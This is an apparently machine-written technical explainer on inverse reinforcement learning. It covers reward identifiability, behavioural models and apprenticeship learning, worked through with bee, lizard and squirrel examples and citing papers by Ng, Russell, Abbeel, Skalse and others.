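# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering an unknown reward or acting well by it

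## What does inverse reinforcement learning take in, and what can it be asked to give back?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. A reward is a numerical score for what happens, and ordinary reinforcement learning takes it as given and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, the observed agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert" or "teacher"), and the system that watches and must then act is the learner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL to the study of revealed preference in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

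Engineers turn to IRL largely because good rewards are hard to write down. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car merging into heavy motorway traffic. A designer could award a point for every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the nearest vehicle, and subtract one for every action that does the opposite. This reward covers slowing to the speed of the traffic but not keeping a safe distance, and once the designer adds distance, they have to balance the different terms by trial and error. Recordings already exist of real drivers who balance speed and distance as they merge.

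### A bee with one decision

Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the following example, which has four states, a bee leaves its hive to look for nectar.

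| State | Action | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | Fly to the clover | The bee arrives | 0 |
| Hive | Fly to the lime tree | Half the time the bee arrives; half the time the wind forces it back to the hive | 0 |
| Clover | Drink | The trip ends | 6 |
| Lime tree | Drink | The trip ends | 10 |
| Trip over | None | Nothing further | 0 |

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. The bee has a choice only at the hive, so its policy comes down to how often it picks the lime tree. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives after $t$ steps shrinks by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total for one trip is

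$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and the value of a policy is the average of $G$ over everything that might happen. Always flying to the clover has value $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. Always trying for the lime tree has a value $V$ that satisfies $V = 0.9\,(\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 V)$, because after a failed attempt the bee is back where it began. That gives $V = 8.18$, so the lime tree is the better choice in spite of the wind. These two numbers are also the action values at the hive, written $Q^*(s,a)$: what the bee can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as possible from then on.

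Philosophers and economists more often use a utility function, which assigns a number to each final outcome. A reward function determines a utility function if we treat each whole trip as an outcome. For example, the trip "blown back twice, lime tree on the third attempt" has utility $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. A policy is a lottery over such trips, and its value is the lottery's expected utility.

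The reverse does not always hold. Suppose a trip is worth 10 if the bee gets through on its first attempt and 0 if the wind turns it back even once. Let $a$ be the reward for a setback. A trip with one setback must total 0, so $a + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ and $a = -9$. A trip with two setbacks then totals $-9 + 0.9 \times 0 = -9$, when it should also be 0. No reward function with a fixed discount can express this preference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the general condition: preferences over histories that satisfy five axioms, and only those, have a utility of the form

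$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is the first transition, $h$ is the rest of the history, and the discount may differ from one transition to another. (A discount of zero after a setback takes care of the fussy bee.) *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar result and applies it to IRL. Plain summed reward is enough only if the demonstrator's preferences obey an additivity axiom on top of the usual axioms of expected utility, and where they do not, a reward function may be a poor record of what the demonstrator wants. Anyone who runs standard IRL has therefore assumed something about the demonstrator's preferences before seeing it do anything.

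### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

Stuart Russell proposed the inverse problem in 1998. As Adams, Cody and Beling report in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022), he took three things as given: the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches the agent, and a model of the environment. The task was to determine from these the reward function that the agent optimises, but he offered no algorithm for doing so.

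*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms. The first two need the demonstrator's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite number of trajectories, which are records of the demonstrator's states and actions. Ng and Russell wanted to recover the reward for two reasons: to explain natural behaviour, such as the foraging bees and singing birds cited in lecture slides from McGill University (2024), and to build apprentices, machines that learn a skill from a demonstrator. They preferred that an apprentice learn the reward rather than copy the demonstrator's behaviour because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). For example, a driver still wants to avoid collisions when it snows, even though a policy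 for dry roads no longer suits the conditions.

Control theorists had worked on a version of the question since 1964. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) recounts that Kalman found that year the exact condition for a linear control rule to be optimal in a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Economists came to the question separately through dynamic discrete choice, the study of what a sequence of decisions reveals about the decider's utility. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this tradition from Rust's 1987 work.

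In the formal definition that Arora and Doshi use, the learner receives an MDP with the reward missing, together with the demonstrator's policy or a set of its trajectories, and must return the reward that best explains this behaviour. Besides the behaviour, then, the learner has the list of states and actions, and usually the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Often it also has a list of features (measurable properties such as speed or distance from the next car) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so it only has to find the weights. In the best-known early application, a learner estimated how an expert pilot of a model helicopter weighted 24 such features, and reinforcement learning on the resulting reward then taught the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

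### From reward to behaviour

The learner also needs a behavioural model, a rule for how an agent with a given reward would act, and this input causes most of the trouble. Skalse and Abate treat three such models as standard.

The simplest model, and the one Ng and Russell used, takes the demonstrator to be optimal. It never takes an action that falls short of the best available:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

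Under this model the bee always flies to the lime tree. An observer who knows the wind can conclude only that the clover is worth at most ten elevenths of the lime tree. If the lime tree is worth 10, any value for the clover up to 9.09 fits the behaviour equally well, and this kind of ambiguity affects the whole field. The conclusion also depends on the observer being right about the wind. Someone who thinks that nine flights in ten fail would calculate that the clover is worth at most 53% of the lime tree, and so would rule out the true figure of 60%. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, even a mild error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

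People make mistakes, and the second model allows for them. Boltzmann rationality, or softmax over action values, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. When $\beta$ is zero, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its choices become closer to optimal. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bee picks the lime tree about 80% of the time.

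The third model is maximum causal entropy. Here the demonstrator does maximise something exactly, but the something includes a bonus for randomness:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. The solution is again a softmax, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha\big)$, over "soft" action values that count future randomness as a benefit:

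$$Q^S(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big],$$

with $s'$ for the next state. For the bee with $\alpha = 2$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$, the share of flights to the lime tree comes out at 82%. The two extra points arise because a failed flight to the lime tree returns the bee to the hive, where it has another choice to randomise over, and this model puts a value on that. Skalse and Abate mention one way to defend the model as a description of people: someone with limited powers of calculation will presumably avoid strategies that a single slip would ruin.

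Economists explain the same formula differently. They assume that the agent is strictly optimal, but that at every step each action carries a bonus or penalty that the agent can see and the observer cannot. Kang proves that if these shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, and $\alpha$ is 1, the two models have identical action values and identical policies, so an observer could not distinguish them from any record of states and actions, however long. The bee's trips to the clover could be randomness for its own sake, as in the first model, or trips on which the clover was the better choice for reasons only the bee knew.

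### A reward, an equal or a superior

Skalse and Abate note that what inverse reinforcement learning should return depends on how the result will be used. A biologist who studies the bee wants its true motives, whereas an engineer who wants to copy the bee can accept false ones if they help. One can also ask for a policy that serves the bee's own reward better than the bee does. If a bee picks the lime tree 80% of the time and the true rewards are 6 and 10, as in the table, its policy has a value of 7.31.

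If the request is for the reward itself, comparing the inferred numbers directly with the true ones is a bad test. A learner that puts the clover at 0 and the lime tree at 10 is off by 6, yet a bee that maximised this reward would fly where it should. A learner that puts them at 9.5 and 10 is off by only 3.5, but a bee that maximised that reward would go to the clover. Doubling both numbers would not change where the bee flies. Arora and Doshi reject direct comparison for these reasons.

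A fairer test is whether the inferred reward still leads to good choices when conditions change, since that was the reason for wanting a reward. Suppose an observer watches a bee that always picks the lime tree, and infers a reward of 9 for the clover, which is consistent with every flight. Then the wind strengthens, and only three in ten flights to the lime tree get through. The lime tree is still the right choice, with a value of 7.30, but the observer's reward gives the clover a value of $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, so a learner that relies on it will choose the clover and collect only 5.4. Adams and colleagues list as an advantage of IRL that a reward, unlike a policy, still applies when the environment changes. That is true of the demonstrator's actual reward but not necessarily of the inferred one, and Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard behavioural models can guarantee it.

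The second thing we can ask for is a policy about as good as the demonstrator's, which is called apprenticeship learning. The policy is judged by its value under the true reward, so here the learner succeeds if it scores about 7.31. It can do this by copying the bee's choices, which is imitation in the strict sense, or by optimising a reward that happens to lead to good flights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) presented an algorithm that matches the demonstrator's average totals on a set of features. They proved that it performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

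The evidence is mixed on whether an apprentice does better by estimating a reward first. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared IRL with methods that learn a policy directly. With complicated rewards and a fixed environment, estimating the reward mostly added error. With simple rewards, or after a change in the environment's dynamics, IRL performed clearly better. The same researchers later found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards if it had a good representation of the reward and the transitions.

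The third request is for a policy better than the demonstrator's. Always flying to the lime tree is worth 8.18, so the bee's regret, the amount it loses by not following the best available policy, is 0.87. A learner could in principle gain that amount. Inverse learning error, a common measure that Arora and Doshi favour over comparing rewards or policies, is the size of the gap between the demonstrator's value and the learner's, both under the true reward. It doesn't distinguish doing better than the demonstrator from doing worse by the same amount. A learner that always picks the lime tree has an error of 0.87, and so does a much worse learner that picks it only 52% of the time. This does no harm when the demonstrator is optimal, because no learner can then do better.

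It is also much less clear how the learner can know that it has improved on the bee. Suppose three observers have the same complete record, in which 80% of choices at the hive go to the lime tree. The first assumes Boltzmann rationality, concludes that the lime tree is better and the clover flights are errors, and advises the bee to stop making them. The second assumes optimality. An optimal agent mixes two actions only when it is indifferent between them, so this observer puts the clover's reward at exactly ten elevenths of the lime tree's and sees nothing to improve. The third, an economist, assumes that private shocks affect the bee's choices. On that assumption, the first observer's advice would make the bee worse off, because it would cancel the trips on which the clover was the right choice. All three fit the data perfectly and differ only in their behavioural model, which each assumed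 before seeing any flights.

### Learning a utility function in order to surpass people

The third request matters most to researchers who hope that AI systems will one day pursue human aims more capably than humans can. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function should capture what humans care about, so that a system that optimises it well leaves people better off than they could have made themselves. He points out that much work on IRL has the more modest goal of imitation, which at best matches human performance.

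Shah treats this first as a question about definitions and only then as one about engineering. He assumes that the learner has unlimited computation and can collect any data, even by placing a person in an arbitrary simulated world with false memories and watching what they do. This sets aside every practical difficulty, such as a system acting on its estimate too early. He still doubts that the project is the right one to pursue. In the discussion below the essay, he gives the same reason that the bee example illustrates, which is that a system can do better than people only if it has a good model of their mistakes.

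Readers there raised a different worry, that the utility function to be learned may not exist. Someone with other memories would be a different person with different values, so the simulated worlds might not reveal one consistent utility function. Shah agreed that if this is right, no plan in which an AI maximises expected utility can work, and he did not try to resolve the problem. He did answer the complaint that people contradict themselves too much to have a utility function at all. He replied that one could in theory rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a function for which that sequence is optimal. This shows that such a function exists, if one accepts the ranking. But the whole difficulty is in producing the ranking, and one commenter objected that "best" is itself a value judgement that nobody has said how to extract from behaviour.

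## Why does behaviour not determine the reward?

Behaviour does not determine the reward because many rewards lead to the same policy. This is true even if the demonstrator has a reward, follows the assumed behavioural model exactly and can be watched forever. Whether people have a utility function is a separate question, and demonstrators that make other kinds of mistakes bring further problems. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which it takes an action converges on that action's probability under its policy. If it also keeps trying every action, the observer can learn the transition probabilities by counting too. The observer would then know the policy and the environment perfectly, but still not know which of the rewards that fit them is the demonstrator's.

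### Ng and Russell's condition

A lizard moves between a sunny rock and the shade. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place, and its moves always succeed. It always chooses the sun. Which rewards would make this behaviour optimal?

Ng and Russell found the general answer for rewards that depend only on the state. Write the reward as a column $R$ with one number per state, and let $P_a$ be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of each next state after action $a$. Let $a_1$ stand for whatever the demonstrator does in each state. (We can relabel the actions to make this true.) The value of always taking $a_1$ is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator lands:

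$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action would be a better first step in any state, that is, when $R + \gamma P_{a_1}V \ge R + \gamma P_a V$ for every other action $a$. The reward now is the same on both sides and drops out. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, follows the same steps to $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$. Putting in the expression for $V$ gives the condition:

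$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

With the states in the order shade, sun, the lizard's matrices are

$$P_{\text{sun}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{shade}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both rows of the condition come down to $V(\text{sun}) \ge V(\text{shade})$. Since the lizard's next stop is the sun wherever it starts, these two values differ only in the first reward. So the policy is optimal if and only if $R(\text{sun}) \ge R(\text{shade})$. An unlimited record of the lizard's movements has told us the order of two numbers. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, and so do 1,000 and 999.

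A reward of zero everywhere also fits the lizard's behaviour. If $R = 0$, the left side of the condition is zero whatever the matrices are, so the condition holds for any policy in any environment. Every policy earns the same total reward, so going to the sun every time is optimal. The same is true of any constant reward, because all states then have the same value. Requiring a strict inequality would exclude the zero reward, but it would still allow a reward that is only a billionth higher in the sun than in the shade.

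Ng and Russell therefore needed another way to choose among rewards. They preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. According to The Gradient, they also added an adjustable penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. These preferences are sensible, but nothing in the lizard's behaviour suggests that its own reward has either property.

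### Rewards that differ and behaviour that doesn't

Two kinds of change to a reward never affect which policies are optimal. One is to multiply it by a positive number, which multiplies every policy's value by the same amount. The other is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, the state's "potential", and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

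Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what happens to each quantity along the way. Over a whole trip, the additions to the reward come to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

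Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, and the agent can do nothing about where it starts.

We can check this for the lizard. Suppose its true reward is 1 for each step it begins in the sun and 0 for each step it begins in the shade, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying in the sun forever is then worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and starting in the shade and moving straight to the sun is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. We now give the sun a potential of 10 and the shade a potential of 0.

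| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Action value, true | Action value, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade to sun | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shade to shade | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Sun to sun | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sun to shade | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

Under both rewards, going to the sun beats going to the shade by 0.9 from either starting point. But the first reward describes a lizard that enjoys basking, while the second describes one that gets nothing from basking but likes arriving in the sun and hates leaving it. No record of the lizard's behaviour in this environment can show which reward it has.

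### What a noisy demonstrator adds

The optimal lizard revealed only that the sun was at least as good. A lizard whose choices follow a softmax reveals more, because how often it chooses the sun depends on how much better the sun is. If it is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.9 makes it choose the sun 71% of the time. Doubling the true reward would double the gap and raise that figure to 86%, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can infer the scale of the reward from the lizard's behaviour. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't distinguish a doubled reward from a doubled $\beta$. Shaping, however, leaves the gap at 0.9, so the lizard still chooses the sun 71% of the time.

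Cao and colleagues give the complete set of rewards for a demonstrator that follows the maximum causal entropy model, which they call entropy-regularised. In that model, $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals the soft value of the action minus the soft value of the state. The action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so we can rearrange to get the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

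Their theorem is that $v$ can be any function of the state. For each choice of $v$, this formula gives the only reward for which the observed policy is optimal and $v$ is the value function. The rearrangement shows only that every fitting reward has this form. To show that every $v$ works, they compare the chosen $v$ with the actual value function of the reward that the formula produces. Discounting shrinks any difference between the two at each step, so the largest difference cannot be above zero and the smallest cannot be below it, which means the two are equal.

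If we set $v$ to zero everywhere, the lizard's reward becomes −0.34 for going to the sun and −1.24 for going to the shade (with $\alpha = 1$). A lizard with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead, and it also goes to the sun 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues observe that a common version of maximum entropy IRL effectively sets $v$ to zero, and so implicitly treats the demonstrator as short-sighted.

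Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free, one for each state. For the lizard, two of the four are free. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state, so raising all of those values equally doesn't change it. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, the economists Magnac and Thesmar had found much the same thing in 2002.

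An observer can narrow the set of possible rewards by assuming more. Suppose the reward depends only on where the lizard is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this assumption fixes the reward up to an added constant exactly when shaping with any potential that varies between states makes the reward depend on the action. The lizard's environment meets this condition, so choosing the sun 71% of the time implies that the sun is worth exactly 1 more than the shade. But the lizard that likes arriving also chooses the sun 71% of the time. An observer who made the same assumption about that lizard would wrongly conclude that it likes basking, and its behaviour would fit that conclusion perfectly.

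### A second discount factor or a second environment

According to Cao and colleagues, behaviour does not determine the reward because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what comes later. The observer sees only the combination, so the remedy is to observe behaviour where the two are combined in a different proportion.

Suppose a second lizard has the same reward but less patience, with $\gamma = 0.5$. If these lizards like basking, the impatient one will choose the sun 62% of the time. If they like arriving and hate leaving, it will choose the sun 99% of the time. The two rewards, which were indistinguishable in the patient lizard, now predict different behaviour.

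In general, each demonstrator's policy gives its own expression for the shared reward, and the two must agree. Marking the second demonstrator with a tilde, we have

$$\alpha \log \pi + v - \gamma P v = \alpha \log \tilde\pi + \tilde v - \tilde\gamma \tilde P \tilde v$$

for every state and action, where the unknowns are the two value functions. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems "value-distinguishing" if the equation $w - \gamma P w = \tilde w - \tilde\gamma \tilde P \tilde w$ forces at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ to be the same in every state. If the pair passes this test, they prove, at most one reward fits both policies, apart from an added constant that affects neither. The lizard's environment passes for any two different discount factors.

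Passing the test is not always enough in practice. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the second lizard would choose the sun 70.9% of the time if it likes basking and 72.9% if it likes arriving, and an observer would need thousands of choices to tell which it likes. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. An observer must also find two demonstrators that have the same reward but different discount factors, and know what those factors are.

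A deadline can also make the reward recoverable, with only one demonstrator. If the lizard's day ends at nightfall, its last move can't affect any later ones, so that choice depends only on the immediate reward. The choice before it also depends on what happens one step later. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, prove that a deadline is often enough to recover a reward that doesn't change over time, provided that the observer knows what, if anything, the final state is worth. Two moves are enough in the lizard's case.

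The second demonstrator can instead have the same discount factor and a different environment. A keeper could pick the lizard up after every choice and toss a coin to decide where to put it down. The lizard's choices would then no longer affect its future, so they would depend only on the immediate reward for each choice. The basking lizard would choose each place half the time. If the other lizard's 9 and −9 are rewards for *setting off*, it would set off for the sun nearly every time, so we could tell the two apart.

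But if those are rewards for actually *arriving* and *leaving*, it too would choose at random, since its choices no longer affect whether it arrives. Cao and colleagues' result for two environments depends on attaching the reward to the state and the action. If rewards attach to the transitions that actually occur, shaping doesn't change behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor, so observing behaviour in another such environment can never reveal the shaping. This kind of ambiguity is also harmless in those environments, at least to someone who only wants to know how to act.

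### Enough for one use and not for another

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction between ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't. They group all possible rewards in two ways, once by the data each reward would produce and once by the answer it would lead to for the learner's question. The data are good enough for the question if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same answer.

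They find that both softmax models determine the reward up to shaping and one further change, "S′-redistribution", which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. An optimal policy narrows down the reward much less, because one can choose a new value for every state and then any rewards that keep the same actions best. The following summary combines these findings with the later results of Skalse and Abate.

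| What the learner observes in full | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy after a change in transitions or discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Settled | Not settled, with trivial exceptions | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Settled | Settled | No guarantee |

The condition "uses every optimal action" in the first row rules out a reward of zero for the lizard that always goes to the sun, since a lizard with no preferences would also have to use the shade. Without this condition, a learner might infer a reward of zero and then sit in the shade.

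The ranking of the other policies matters when the learner can't find the best one and has to settle for a good one. If someone takes the best of three routes to work every day, we never find out which is second best. We can find out if they sometimes choose badly, because they take the second-best route more often than the worst.

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can require different behaviour after a small change to that environment. Skalse and Abate give an example with a grid and a slippery floor. An agent that steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. The first reward is 1 for any of these three landings and −1 for their mirror images on the left. The second is −1 for landing directly right, 3 for up and right, and 1 for down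 and right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both rewards average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. If the floor dries, so that every step goes exactly where the agent aims it, the agent should still go right under the first reward but left under the second.

Changing the discount factor causes a different problem. Suppose an agent can go to its goal directly or by way of a stopover. Now we add $0.9X$ to the reward for going to the stopover and subtract $X$ from the reward for leaving it on the next step. This change is like a loan with interest. It makes no difference to an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, whatever the size of $X$, but an agent with $\gamma = 0.89$ gains $0.01X$ from it. If $X$ is 1,000, the gain is 10, which may be more than anything else at stake.

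Skalse and Abate prove that this happens whatever the true reward is. After any change in the transitions, or any change in the discount factor that could affect a decision, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as different from each other as two rewards can be in the new environment. Their result on transitions requires rewards that vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes, so that theorem doesn't apply. But the example of the keeper and his coin shows that a change in the transitions can still separate two rewards of this kind.

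These results concern what the data guarantee. A learner built to favour small, simple rewards would probably never propose a loan of 1,000 and might do well in the new environment, but its success would come from that built-in preference. Collecting better data can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that behaviour from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees transfer even when the reward remains partly unknown.

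### Estimating every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward by some rule, a learner can keep them all. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take as their target the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards between −1 and 1. In this setting a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

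$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_h(a \mid s) = 0],$$

where $h$ is the step, $V$ is any function of the state that is zero after the last step, and $A$ is any penalty of zero or more. The last term applies only to actions the demonstrator never takes. This closely resembles the formula of Cao and colleagues. The free choice of values is still there, but the observed frequencies have gone, and in their place is a penalty that could be any size.

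In practice the learner must estimate the transitions and the policy, so it recovers only an approximate set of rewards. Metelli and colleagues measure the error as the largest distance from any reward in either the true or the estimated set to the closest reward in the other. They prove that small errors in the estimated environment cause only small errors in the set, as long as the learner also correctly identifies which actions the demonstrator uses.

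If we restrict the rewards, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can cause a large error in the set of rewards we recover. Suppose one action leads to a good room with probability 0.501 and to a bad room otherwise, while a second action leads to each room half the time. The demonstrator takes the first action. If rewards depend only on the state, we can conclude that the good room is worth at least as much as the bad one. But a learner that estimates the probability at 0.499 will conclude the reverse, and the set it recovers stays far from the true one however small the error. When rewards can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the first action compensates for the error. So the assumption that gave us a definite answer for the lizard can also make the answer sensitive to small estimation errors. Metelli and colleagues add that this is a limitation of recovering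 the set through estimated transitions, and doesn't mean that such rewards are unlearnable in general.

They also work out how much data the task needs when the learner can sample any state and action it likes. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a probability of failure $\delta$, the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

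Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Doubling the number of steps takes about eight times as many, or about four times if the transitions are the same at every step. Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

If the behavioural model is right, the set contains the demonstrator's true reward, whereas a single reward chosen for its simplicity or margin may not be the true one. But the set also contains the zero reward, because Metelli and colleagues don't require the demonstrator to use every optimal action. They leave open how to select a reward from the set, which is a problem for a learner that has to act, since different rewards may lead to different policies.

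## How can a learner match a demonstrator on a reward it never identifies?

A learner can match a demonstrator without identifying the true reward if it finds a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under every possible reward, since the true reward is one of them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses this idea. It needs no behavioural model, because its guarantee is relative to what the demonstrator actually did, whether the demonstrator was optimal, careless or bad at the task.

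### Matching totals instead of rewards

A squirrel gathers an average of 0.6 baskets of acorns and 0.4 baskets of berries a day. We can measure these amounts, but we don't know how much it values either food. Suppose each basket of a given food adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the squirrel's reward. Then a learner that brings home the same average amounts does as well on average by the squirrel's standards, whether the squirrel cares mostly about acorns, mostly about berries, or would rather have no berries.

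In general, Abbeel and Ng describe each state $s$ by $k$ features $\phi(s)$, each between 0 and 1, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$ with unknown weights. The value of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \text{where } \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

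The $k$ numbers in $\mu(\pi)$ are the policy's feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average. The squirrel's are $(0.6, 0.4)$. Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of these, and the weights have length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \ \le\ \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

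This holds for every such $w$, so the learner never has to choose one. The limit on the length of $w$ only sets the scale of the reward. Without it, multiplying the reward by a million would also multiply the gap between learner and demonstrator by a million.

### Finding a policy that matches

The learner chooses actions, not totals, so it still has to find a policy with the right feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng assume that it has a planner, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that returns the best policy for any reward it receives. Their algorithm then works as follows:

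1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If this margin is $\varepsilon$ or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the planner to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

A simpler version, the projection algorithm, keeps a running blend of the policies found so far. In each round it sets the reward weights to the demonstrator's totals minus the blend's, finds the best policy for those weights, and mixes that policy into the blend in the proportion that brings the blend's totals closest to the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) identified this procedure as the conditional gradient method, a standard technique in convex optimisation.

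Suppose the learner can stay in the nest all day, which yields $(0, 0)$, work the oaks, which yields $(1.0, 0.2)$, or work the hedge, which yields $(0.2, 1.0)$. It starts in the nest, at a distance of 0.72 from the squirrel's totals. The first three rounds go like this:

| Round | Weights on acorns and berries | Best policy for them | Blend's totals afterwards | Distance from the squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
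| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | Oaks | 0.65, 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 2 | −0.05, 0.27 | Hedge | 0.53, 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.04 | Oaks | 0.58, 0.35 | 0.06 |

In round 2 the algorithm gives acorns a slightly negative weight, and in round 3 it gives them a higher weight than berries. These weights show where the blend falls short of the squirrel in that round, and are not successive estimates of what the squirrel wants. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward function" in step 2 as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from every policy found so far.

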